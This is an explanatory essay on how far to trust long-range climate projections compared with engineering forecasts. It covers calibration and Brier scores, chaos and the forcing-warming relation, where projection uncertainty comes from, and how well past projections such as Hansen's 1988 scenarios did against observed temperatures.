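# How much confidence to place in long-range climate projections, compared with forecasts of engineering projects

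## What makes a long-range forecast well calibrated?

Climate projections estimate how temperature, rainfall, sea level and other features of the climate would change over decades or centuries under stated assumptions, chiefly about greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists make them with computer models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Forecasts of engineering projects estimate what a railway, dam or power station will cost and when it will open. Engineers usually make them by adding up quantities of work, prices and durations. Governments rely on both when they commit money for decades. To plan a sea wall, for instance, a government needs to estimate how much the sea could rise, what the wall will cost and when it will be finished.

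One might expect engineers to forecast better than climate scientists, because engineers have some control over what they forecast, while nobody controls the climate, a nonlinear system in which very small disturbances can grow into large ones. Testing this means scoring both records fairly, which requires a few distinctions that people often blur in everyday speech.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

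A forecast states unconditionally what will happen. "Next winter will be warmer than average in northern Europe" is a forecast, and so is "the bridge will open by June 2031 and cost no more than £400 million". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the term only for attempts to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, for example over a season, a year or a decade. The glossary of its sixth assessment, IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, gives this definition.

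A projection is a statement of what would happen if given conditions held. A climate scientist might project that the world will warm two to three degrees by 2100 if emissions follow a certain path. A tunnelling engineer might project that a job will take four years if the boring machines advance fifteen metres a day and the ground matches the test boreholes.

The conditions often come from a scenario, an internally consistent description of a possible future. In a climate scenario, population might peak in mid-century, coal use decline and emissions halve by 2060. In a construction scenario, steel prices might double and a strike might close the site for a winter. A scenario need not have a probability attached, and the IPCC glossary states that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts".

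The fair test of the scientist's projection is whether the model gives the right warming for the emissions that did occur. The projection has not failed just because emissions took a different path from the one assumed. The engineer's four-year estimate should also be judged with its conditions in mind, but it may not be, since they can easily be left out between the engineer's report and the minister's announcement. The public then hears an unconditional forecast that the engineer never made.

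### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). For example, about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance should happen. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration from one failed forecast at 70%.

Forecasters usually give a range for a quantity such as a temperature or a cost. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside these ranges, measures how well calibrated the forecasts are. Ranges given with 90% confidence should contain about 90% of outcomes. If they contain only 60%, the forecaster was overconfident.

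Sharpness is how narrow or decisive forecasts are, whether or not they prove right. A cost range of £390–410 million is sharper than £300–600 million, and a 95% chance of rain is sharper than a 55% chance. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. Readers can therefore see how sharp a forecast is as soon as it is published, but can't check its calibration until the outcomes are known. This is a problem for long-range work, because a forecaster can look impressive for decades just by narrowing the range.

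The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster says 70% ten times and seven of the events occur, those seven contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the other three contribute (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 each, so the score is (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

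One advantage of the rule is that it rewards honesty. If a person believes the chance of an event is 70% and announces a probability of q, their expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.7.

Whether a Brier score of 0.21 is good depends on the forecast it is compared with. A skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast, here as one minus the ratio of the two Brier scores. Against a reference forecast that is always 50%, the skill is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 0.16. But if events of this kind are known to happen 70% of the time, the reference forecast is also 70%, its Brier score is also 0.21, and the skill is zero. The table extends the example to a hundred events, seventy of which occur.

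| What the forecaster says | Brier score | Skill against "always 70%" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0 |
| 100% every time | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| 90% for sixty events (54 occur), 40% for the other forty (16 occur) | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The forecaster in the second row is perfectly calibrated but tells people only what they could have looked up. The one in the third row is as sharp as possible but would have done better to profess ignorance. Only the forecaster in the last row separates the likelier events from the less likely while staying calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues recommend this aim of being as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

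They also showed that a calibration check can easily miss the difference. In their simulation, a computer drew 10,000 outcomes, each scattered around a centre that moved from one draw to the next. The ideal forecaster knew the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, with ranges about 40% wider. Both passed a check of where the outcomes fell within their forecast distributions. A third forecaster nearly passed too, despite picking each forecast at random from three flawed forecasters, one of whom ran high, one low, and one too wide. Every forecast it issued was wrong, but the errors cancelled out when the results were pooled. A good overall coverage figure can hide the same problem, so it helps to check how the forecasts did in separate groups.

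### The weather forecasters' record

Calibration is easiest to achieve and check for rain forecasts, because the outcome is known within a day or so, a gauge can measure it, and forecasters make a new forecast every day. The US National Weather Service has issued official rain probabilities since 1965. Murphy and Winkler's *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes meteorology as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

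In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler (1973) reported on four experienced forecasters in Denver who estimated high and low temperatures between August 1972 and March 1973. Two of them gave ranges meant to contain the actual temperature with a fixed probability. They set these ranges by working out the temperatures at which they would have taken either side of an even bet. Their 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 60 times out of 132, or 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges did so 97 times, or 73%. These rates are about as close to 50% and 75% as one could expect from so few cases.

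Murphy and Winkler gave the other two forecasters ranges 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide, centred on each forecaster's own best guess, and asked how likely each range was to contain the actual temperature. The forecasters' answers averaged 60% and 80%, but the ranges contained the temperature only 46% and 66% of the time. It may be harder to put a probability on someone else's range than to choose one's own, but different people did the two tasks, so the contrast may only reflect who was in which pair. Either way, experience with daily feedback did not prevent overconfidence in an unfamiliar format. A later paper, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), still concluded that weather forecasters can give such probabilities "in a reliable manner".

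For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), the industrial engineers Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 rain forecasts that the American broadcaster published for 42 places over 14 months. In the near term, probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The channel issued that forecast 4,930 times, too many for luck to explain the gap. If the true probability had been 20%, the observed rate should have been within about 1.5 percentage points of that. Bickel and Kim suspected the tools, because the channel's meteorologists changed the verbal description (such as "partly cloudy") rather than the probability itself, and software adjusted the probability to match.

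Bickel and Kim also note that predictability falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but calibration need not. Events given a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time, whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. Forecasts should only become less sharp with distance, so an honest forecast for a remote date will usually be vague. The Weather Channel's forecasts were not well calibrated even over ten days. From the seventh day on, most of its probabilities had about zero skill, and they avoided the middle of the scale. Eight days ahead, it forecast 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. Human forecasters rarely adjusted the probabilities beyond day six, so these were close to raw computer output.

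Recent work suggests that computer forecasts still need correcting. *Radar Maxima* (2025) found that raw rain probabilities from ICON-D2-EPS, a weather ensemble (a set of model runs that differ in their starting state or settings), were markedly too high wherever they exceeded 5%. Probabilities from a recalibrated product were also too high, but by less. Its test was easier, however, because the researchers checked it against the kind of radar data it had learned from, while they checked the raw output against rain gauges. The US Weather Prediction Center publishes its Brier scores month by month, and this kind of routine scoring lets forecasters notice such errors.

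*Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) tested ways of turning hourly chances of rain into six-hour ones, using weather from 2025. A naive method that treated the six hours as independent was consistently overconfident, giving probabilities of rain that were too high. With a 10% chance of rain in each hour, the chance of at least one wet hour in six would be 47% if the hours were independent, but 10% if wet hours always came together. Real wet hours cluster, so the naive method counts the same storm several times. The same mistake also occurs in longer-range forecasts.

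### Why distant forecasts resist the test

Move the horizon from tomorrow to thirty years and most of this apparatus stops working. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went looking for the track record of forecasts that reached ten years ahead or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that he could learn little of value from what he found. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark. One from 1964 promised that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what would count as reliable. Others are precise but the data are missing: a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 ran into two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. Few forecasters had stated a probability. Fewer still had left anything to compare against, so there was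 no telling whether a correct forecast had been hard or easy. (Predicting with 50% confidence that a fair coin will land heads gives excellent calibration.)

Even the best studies of expert judgement have tested few long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. Tetlock's earlier project included forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. More of the long-range results appeared in 2023.

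Even after a long wait, a forecaster has only a few outcomes to check. For the ten 70% forecasts described earlier, any result from four to ten successes would pass Bickel and Kim's statistical test. They excluded any probability that the channel had used fewer than 40 times. A climatologist who made one forecast for each consecutive thirty-year period would need 1,200 years to collect 40 outcomes.

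Issuing long-range climate forecasts more often adds only limited evidence about their calibration, because the forecasts overlap. A forecast for 2000–2030 and another for 2001–2031 share 29 years of weather, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Splitting the globe into regions has the same weakness, since a single El Niño or volcanic eruption affects many regions at once. Scoring such forecasts as separate trials counts much of the same evidence more than once. Engineering forecasts are easier to test because hundreds of projects finish in different places under different builders, although a jump in the price of steel can affect many projects from the same period.

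Calibration is also harder to judge when the thing being forecast changes before the outcome is known. Wilks's *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (2000) found that the US Climate Prediction Center's seasonal outlooks for those years were too cool and too dry. The bias seemed clearly related to a climate that had become warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 average the outlooks used as their base. Engineering projects can change in scope. If a railway is approved with eight stations and opens with ten, it is no longer obvious which forecast its final cost should be compared with.

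People who want to know how far to trust a long-range forecast can use three kinds of indirect evidence. They can compare old projections with what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did this for global temperature, but modellers have since replaced the models it tested. They can also test a method over a few years and assume that it works as well over thirty, which is a large assumption given that The Weather Channel's forecasts became less well calibrated between the first day and the seventh. Or they can use reference class forecasting, in which planners forecast a project from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. That works only if the past cases are similar enough, and for the climate as a whole there is only one Earth to study.

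## Why can a warming trend be projected when the weather cannot?

Because so few outcomes can be scored, confidence in a thirty-year climate projection has to rest partly on the physics behind it. The same physics produces the weather, and forecasts of a particular day's weather usually become worthless after about two weeks. Scientists can still project how warm the world would be in 2060 because that projection depends on different information from a forecast of whether it will rain in Paris three weeks from now.

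### How small errors grow

In the early 1960s most meteorologists forecast with linear formulas, which combined features of today's weather in fixed proportions to predict tomorrow's. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, Edward Lorenz decided to test these formulas against a simplified simulation with 12 variables. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he then reduced the problem to three equations, which describe a layer of fluid warmed from below and cooled from above. Although the heating was constant, the computed flow kept reversing direction at irregular intervals.

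Lorenz showed that a system is usually unstable if it stays within bounds but never repeats itself, meaning that two almost identical states can evolve into very different ones. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so he concluded that no method can precisely forecast the sufficiently distant future. He wrote that, for all his results could show, the limit might be "a few days or a few centuries", and he did not give the two-week figure.

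He also reduced the behaviour to a rule that anyone can try on a calculator. You start with a number between 0 and 1. If it is below a half, you double it. If it is above a half, you subtract it from 1 and double the result. Then you repeat the process with the new number. Starting from 0.37, the first five results are 0.74, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 and 0.16. A small error in the starting number doubles at every step, so an error of one millionth grows to about half the whole range in nineteen steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps.

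The long-run average is much easier to predict. For almost any starting number, the sequence eventually spends equal time in every part of the range, and its average settles at 0.5. Someone who has lost track of the sequence can still give the average, because it depends on the rule and not on the start. Similarly, a forecaster in Toronto can't predict the weather on a particular day next July but can be sure that July will be warmer than January, because the city will receive more sunlight. Greenhouse gases also change the amount of energy in the climate system, so their effect on the average persists after the influence of today's weather has faded.

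### From forcing to warming

Radiative forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles, most of which cool the planet) or other drivers. When carbon dioxide builds up, less heat escapes to space, so the planet gains more energy than it loses and warms. As it warms, it gives off more heat, which gradually restores the balance.

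Gregory and Forster (2008), in *Transient climate response estimated from radiative forcing and observed temperature change*, start from this heat balance:

N = F − αΔT

Here F is the forcing, ΔT is the warming, and α is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. N is the heat still flowing in, nearly all of which goes into the ocean. As long as forcing rises fairly steadily, the ocean takes up heat roughly in proportion to the warming at the surface, so N = κΔT for some constant κ. Substituting this into the first equation gives F = (α + κ)ΔT, so warming is proportional to forcing. In the 16 climate models that Gregory and Forster examined, α averaged 1.4 and κ averaged 0.6, so each degree of warming took about 2 watts per square metre of forcing.

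A forecaster doesn't need to know α and κ separately. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise, which in the standard experiment is 1% a year for 70 years. If F2x is the forcing from that doubling, a different amount of forcing ΔF should produce warming in proportion:

ΔT = TCR × ΔF / F2x

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's sixth assessment, gives best estimates of 1.8°C for the TCR, 3.93 watts per square metre for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and 2.72 watts per square metre for the total human-caused forcing between 1750 and 2019. The rule gives 1.8 × 2.72 / 3.93, or 1.25°C. The chapter's fuller calculation gives 1.29°C of human-caused warming over the same period, with a range of 0.99 to 1.65°C.

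Forcing has risen since then, partly because countries have cut the aerosol pollution that was masking some of the warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 3.10 watts per square metre for 1750–2025. The rule now gives 1.42°C of warming. The paper estimates human-induced warming in 2025 at 1.37°C, and the observed warming was 1.39°C, give or take 0.13°C.

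This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The forcing is counted from 1750 and the warming from the 1850–1900 average, so they cover slightly different periods. The forcing is also uncertain, mainly because of aerosols. With the same TCR, the ends of the IPCC's forcing range for 2019 would give 0.90°C and 1.59°C of warming. Scientists also based their estimate of the TCR partly on the historical warming, so the rule was bound to give a result somewhere near the observations. A real test needs models published before the warming happened, like those that Hausfather and colleagues scored.

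Warming over thirty years can be easier to project than warming over one. Internal variability (fluctuations that the climate produces by itself, such as El Niño) left the observed temperature 0.06°C below the human-induced level in 2022 and 0.15°C above it in 2024. Human-induced warming is about 0.27°C per decade, or less than 0.03°C a year, so these fluctuations easily hide a single year's warming. Thirty years at that rate would add about 0.8°C, several times more than either of those deviations.

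### When the rule breaks down

The proportional rule gives the same warming for a given forcing whether that forcing took a week or a century to build up, which is wrong for volcanic eruptions. A large eruption throws up particles that block sunlight, but most of them are gone within a few years, before the ocean cools much. Gregory and Forster analysed existing simulations of 1970–1999 from one climate model. In runs with only human-caused forcing, the correlation between forcing and temperature was 0.96. When the runs also included eruptions and changes in the sun, the correlation between total forcing and temperature was 0.41. Gregory and Forster therefore left out the years that eruptions had strongly affected.

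The rule also fails when forcing stops rising. If carbon dioxide doubled and then stayed at that level, warming would stop at 1.8°C according to the rule. But the surface would keep warming as the ocean caught up with it and took up less and less heat. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming once the climate has fully adjusted to a doubling, called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, is 3°C. The rule therefore leaves out about two-fifths of the eventual warming, although much of that remainder would take centuries to arrive.

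When emissions level off, forcing keeps rising, though more slowly, because carbon dioxide is still accumulating. The ocean then has more time to warm in response, so the warming is somewhat greater than the rule gives for the same forcing. If carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero, the oceans and plants go on absorbing the gas and the forcing from it declines. The rule would give cooling, but the delayed warming roughly offsets the decline. The IPCC chapter by Forster and colleagues concludes that net zero carbon dioxide emissions, along with declining forcing from other sources, would generally be enough to prevent further human-caused warming.

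Even when forcing rises steadily, the rule is only approximate. Gregory and Forster compared warming in the first 70 years of a 1%-a-year rise in carbon dioxide with warming in the next 70. Each period adds about the same forcing, so under the rule each should add about the same warming. But in the 12 models with figures for both periods, the second period's warming was 1.1 to 1.5 times the first's. The rule therefore works best for the next few decades and tends to underestimate warming after that.

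One reason is that α may change as the planet warms. According to the IPCC chapter, feedbacks, particularly from clouds, are expected to amplify warming more as the pattern of surface warming shifts. The energy balance itself may also change in unexpected ways. The imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and Forster and colleagues report in their 2026 update that scientists are still investigating why.

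### Where the uncertainty comes from

A projection for a particular decade can be wrong because the climate fluctuates on its own (internal variability), because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to forcing (model uncertainty), or because emissions differ from those assumed (scenario uncertainty). Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimated the size of each source of uncertainty from 15 climate models run under three emissions scenarios.

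Internal variability stays about the same size however far ahead one looks, so it matters less as the warming grows. Differences between models grow with time, because a model that warms too fast gets further from the truth every decade. The choice of emissions scenario makes little difference for the first thirty years or so, partly because the climate takes time to respond to a change in emissions, but by the end of the century it is the largest source of uncertainty over much of the globe.

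Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the analysis with two later generations of models. The table gives the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe, with the newer generation first and the older in brackets. The shares for internal variability are the remainder after subtracting the other two.

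| Decade projected | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% (55%) | 40% (14%) | 2% (31%) |
| 2045–2054 | 9% (9%) | 65% (26%) | 26% (65%) |
| 2085–2094 | 1% (2%) | 45% (24%) | 54% (74%) |

The two generations of models agree closely about internal variability but not about model or scenario uncertainty. This is partly because the newer models differ more from one another in how strongly they warm, and partly because the older models switched from historical data to scenarios after 2005, nine years before the newer ones did, which gave the scenarios longer to diverge. Hawkins and Sutton had hoped that progress in climate science would reduce model uncertainty, but it was larger in the newer generation.

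The share in the scenario column depends on which scenarios researchers chose to run, because nobody has assigned probabilities to them. Leaving out the highest scenario would have reduced that share without making the future any more certain.

Each source's share of the uncertainty also depends on the size of the region. Averaging over the whole globe cancels out many local fluctuations, while a small area gets the full effect of a shift in the winds. Hawkins and Sutton found that uncertainty relative to the expected warming was lowest about forty years ahead for the global average, but about sixty-five years ahead for the British Isles. Before that point the warming is still small compared with the fluctuations, and afterwards the scenarios and models diverge. A weather forecast is most accurate on the first day, but a planner may get more useful information from climate projections about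 the 2050s than about the next ten years.

For some local quantities, internal variability remains a large source of uncertainty even in long-range projections. In Lehner and colleagues' results for winter precipitation near Seattle, it still accounted for more than 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century. Better models would do little to reduce that part of the uncertainty, so a sound projection would have to give a wide range.

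Lehner and colleagues separated internal variability from the response to forcing by using seven models, each of which a modelling centre had run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting states. The runs of a single model share the same physics and forcing, so they differ only in the internal variability that chaos produces, and their average shows the response to forcing. Hawkins and Sutton had to fit a smooth curve through single runs, a method that can make a slow natural swing look like a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues found that this potential error made up less than 20% of the total uncertainty for global averages but as much as 50% for temperature in the British Isles.

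### Can a slightly wrong model give good probabilities?

Running a model many times addresses ignorance of the starting state, but not errors in the model's equations. These structural errors come from what the model leaves out or represents wrongly, and better parameter values cannot remove them. A group of philosophers and scientists associated with the London School of Economics has argued that structural error is a much more serious threat than chaos. They call the problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitivity to the starting state.

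*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, by Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knows the laws of nature and the present state of the world exactly, and can therefore calculate the future. One apprentice knows the laws but not the exact state. This apprentice can still get sound probabilities by running the equations from many possible starting states and counting how often each outcome occurs. The other apprentice does not know the exact state either, and has equations that are slightly wrong. Frigg and colleagues argue that in a nonlinear model even the slightest structural error can make such probabilities unfit to guide decisions.

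Lorenz's doubling rule can illustrate the worry. Suppose the model multiplies by 2 but the true multiplier is 1.99, and the starting number is known to be between 0.3695 and 0.3705. A forecaster who runs the model from every point in that interval will be certain that the number after five steps is between 0.144 and 0.176, but it will be between 0.199 and 0.231. More runs would not help, because they would all use the same wrong rule.

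The long-run average, however, is 0.50 in the model and about 0.51 in reality, so an error that ruins the forecast for step five barely affects the projected average. But a similar error could do more harm to a projection for another system. Frigg and colleagues based their example on the logistic equation, in which each new value is r times x times (1 − x), where x is the previous value. At r = 3.82 the values vary irregularly, but at r = 3.83 they settle into a repeating cycle of three numbers.

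The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors reject the argument. Part of it relies on structural stability, which a model has if all sufficiently similar models behave in qualitatively the same way. Many nonlinear models lack this property, but that only means that some similar model behaves differently, not that most do, or that the difference is large or appears soon enough to matter. The example of the apprentices rests on one particular change to one equation, so it cannot show what small errors usually do. Winsberg and his co-authors conclude that there is no hawkmoth effect that threatens predictions such as weather forecasts. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) answer that these criticisms fail, and maintain that structural error limits the probabilities that a structurally unstable model can provide.

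Weather forecasting gives some support to Winsberg's side. Every weather model has structural errors, yet forecasters have produced well-calibrated rain probabilities for the next day or two. But raw computer output needs recalibrating, which forecasters can do by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened, and nobody can make that comparison for projections of the 2080s.

It therefore seems reasonable to trust some climate projections much more than others. Global warming under rising forcing depends on conservation of energy, and the near-proportional relation between forcing and temperature appears in models with different structures. A precise probability for summer rainfall in one valley in 2080 lacks this support because it depends on details that models represent differently. Even if the models agreed, they could all contain the same mistake, because modelling groups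 share ideas and code.

### Tipping elements

The case for predictability also depends on the climate continuing to work in roughly the same way while it warms. A tipping element is a part of the climate system that can shift into a different state once it passes a threshold, and may not shift back when the original conditions return. An important example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth.

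In the doubling rule, the starting number did not affect the long-run average because almost every sequence eventually visits the whole range. Lorenz's fluid had two patterns of circulation, but it switched between them so often that a long average would include both. But an ocean circulation with two stable states could stay in either for centuries. The average climate of a given thirty years would then depend on which state the ocean was in, and therefore on the ocean's history. As in weather forecasting, predicting when the circulation will tip into the other state would require knowing its present state quite accurately, as well as its distance from the threshold. Close to the threshold, a chance run of unusual winters might determine when it tips.

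The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* expresses only medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. It expresses more confidence that the circulation will weaken, but low confidence in how much. This uncertainty also appears in temperature projections. Lehner and colleagues found that the choice of scenario is the main source of uncertainty about temperature eight decades ahead almost everywhere, but that differences between models still matter more over the North Atlantic south of Greenland and over the Southern Ocean. They attribute this to disagreement about how changes in circulation will affect the ocean's uptake of heat.

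The range across models may not cover the whole risk of a collapse in the Atlantic circulation, because if all the models made the circulation too stable, none would show a collapse at the right level of warming. A collapse would tend to cool northern Europe, so a forecaster could be roughly right about the global average and still get the direction of change wrong for that region. A smooth regional projection for the late century therefore depends on the path of emissions and on the circulation surviving, though forecasters can easily forget to state the latter.

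## How well have past projections of global temperature done?

Projections of global average temperature are the easiest climate projections to check, because they go back to 1970 and the thermometer record is good. Hausfather and colleagues did the first systematic review of these projections. They compared each one only with temperatures from the years after it was published, because modellers may choose settings that fit the temperatures they already know.

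Hausfather and colleagues looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected global temperature for at least two dates and gave the carbon dioxide concentrations they assumed. They found 11 papers, containing 14 projections. The early projections came from energy balance models, which are simple calculations of the heat the planet gains and loses. Some later ones came from general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and simulate how air and heat move through it. The researchers added the main projections from the IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports, bringing the total to 17. They left the 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years of outcomes were too few for a useful test.

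### Two ways of scoring

The first test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. A projection can fail this test because the modellers got the physics wrong or because they assumed the wrong emissions.

The second test tries to isolate the physics. It rearranges the proportional rule to estimate the TCR from warming and forcing, and Hausfather and colleagues call the result the implied TCR:

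implied TCR = F2x × ΔT / ΔF

They calculated this twice, once from each model's warming and forcing and once from real-world warming and forcing. Both calculations counted only human-caused forcing and used 3.7 watts per square metre for F2x. Modellers who had the physics right but expected too much methane would fail the first test and pass the second, but a government that relied on their projection would still have planned for the wrong temperature.

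Nobody knows the real temperature or forcing exactly, so the researchers combined five temperature records with 1,000 possible histories of the forcing. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observations included zero. A projection could therefore pass without matching the observations closely, as long as the data couldn't rule out a perfect match.

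They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares it with a forecast of no change in temperature. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than the no-change forecast scores 0. A projected trend that is 30% too high or too low scores about 0.7.

Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen passed the second test. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. The table gives the results for some of the projections, with skill scores in brackets.

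| Projection | Years scored | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | Consistent (0.91) | Too high (0.41) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | Too low (0.19) | Too low (0.42) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | Consistent (0.83) | Consistent (0.83) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | Too high (0.38) | Consistent (0.81) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | Too high (0.48) | Consistent (0.79) |
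| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | Too low (0.66) | Too high (0.28) |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | Consistent (0.63) | Consistent (0.86) |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | Consistent (0.81) | Consistent (0.76) |

The three failures on the second test have different causes. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Rasool and Schneider's model responded too weakly mainly because it left out an adjustment in the stratosphere and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem himself in 1975, and his revised projection with Thompson in 1981 did much better. Mitchell's model was too sensitive, but he also assumed too little forcing, so his projected temperatures were almost exactly right.

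Scenario C failed more because of a limitation in the test than because of an error in the model. Its forcing was roughly constant after 2000, so warming was no longer proportional to forcing. Dividing the delayed warming by the small growth in forcing therefore gave a misleadingly large TCR.

### Hansen's Scenario B and the IPCC's first projection

James Hansen, then a NASA scientist, and his colleagues published the best-known of these projections in 1988, the year Hansen testified to the US Congress about global warming. Of their three scenarios, Scenario A assumed exponential growth in emissions and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Hansen and his colleagues described Scenario B, which lay between them, as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

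Scenario B overestimated the warming between 1988 and 2017 by about 54%. Carbon dioxide contributed little to the error. According to Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, the scenario's concentration for 2016 was 401 parts per million, and the actual concentration was 404. But Scenario B had too much methane and far too many halocarbons, the industrial gases that governments began to restrict under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. As a result, its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing.

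The projected warming was 1.54 times the real warming, and the projected forcing was 1.27 times the real forcing. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model's warming per unit of forcing was 1.54 / 1.27, or 1.21 times the real figure. With the correct forcing, the model would still have projected about 21% too much warming because of other errors, so wrong forcing accounts for more than half of the overshoot.

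Part of that 21% arises because the modellers reported air temperature everywhere, while the observed record uses water temperature over the oceans, which has warmed less than the air above it. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this makes the models' trends about 7% too high, so a like-for-like comparison would leave about 13%. Hansen's model also had an equilibrium climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, well above the IPCC's present best estimate of 3°C, so it probably responded too strongly. But natural fluctuations and uncertainty about the real forcing could explain the remaining difference, which is why Scenario B passed the second test.

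Figures for this overshoot differ because they start in different years. Hausfather's 2017 analysis covered 1970 to 2016 and found an overshoot of about 30%, with forcing about 10% too high. This is a more lenient test of the projection because 18 of those years came before Hansen's paper. The part of the overshoot that forcing doesn't explain is still similar, at about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18).

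Scenario A is a useful check on the method because it came from the same model. Its forcing grew 97% too fast, and its skill score on the first test implies that its warming was about 62% too high. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore 1.62 / 1.97, or 0.82 times the real figure. The same model looks 18% too insensitive in Scenario A and about 21% too sensitive in another scenario, most likely because the ocean lags further behind when forcing rises quickly. The second test is therefore too crude to detect errors of 10 or 20% in a model's response.

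The IPCC's 1990 projection was also too warm. Its skill score of 0.63 implies that it overestimated the warming by about 37%. It assumed that emissions would follow a "business as usual" path, with faster growth in carbon dioxide and halocarbons than occurred, and its forcing grew 55% too fast. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives 0.88, so the model warmed about 12% less than the real world for the same forcing. Critics were right that the projected temperatures were too high, but this does not show that the model was too sensitive.

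In a comment under Schmidt's post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. repeated a complaint he had first made in 2008. He accepted that nobody could have predicted emissions, and thought Hansen was right to offer a range of scenarios. But he found it laughable to call Hansen's projection and each of the IPCC's right when they were "not consistent with one another". The projections did differ. Hausfather found that the IPCC's 1995 projection showed warming 28% too slow between 1990 and 2016. Between 1970 and 2016, the 2001 projection was about 14% too slow and the 2007 one 8% too fast.

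Pielke has a point about the word "right", because projections that disagree with each other can all pass a test with wide error bars. But the differences are fairly small for forecasts of a change that had barely begun when the first one appeared. Pielke also wrote that observed temperatures were outside the range of Hansen's three scenarios, but by 2017 they were inside it, between Scenarios B and C.

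### How demanding were the tests?

Whether a projection passed depended partly on how long its record was. The IPCC's 1990 projection passed the first test despite overestimating warming by more than a third, while a 1981 projection by Hansen and colleagues failed after underestimating it by only about 23%. Hansen's projection had 36 years of outcomes, compared with 27 for the IPCC's, which left less room for chance to explain its error. The IPCC's 2001 projection passed the second test, but its skill score could have been anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, too wide a range to tell whether it had beaten a forecast of no change.

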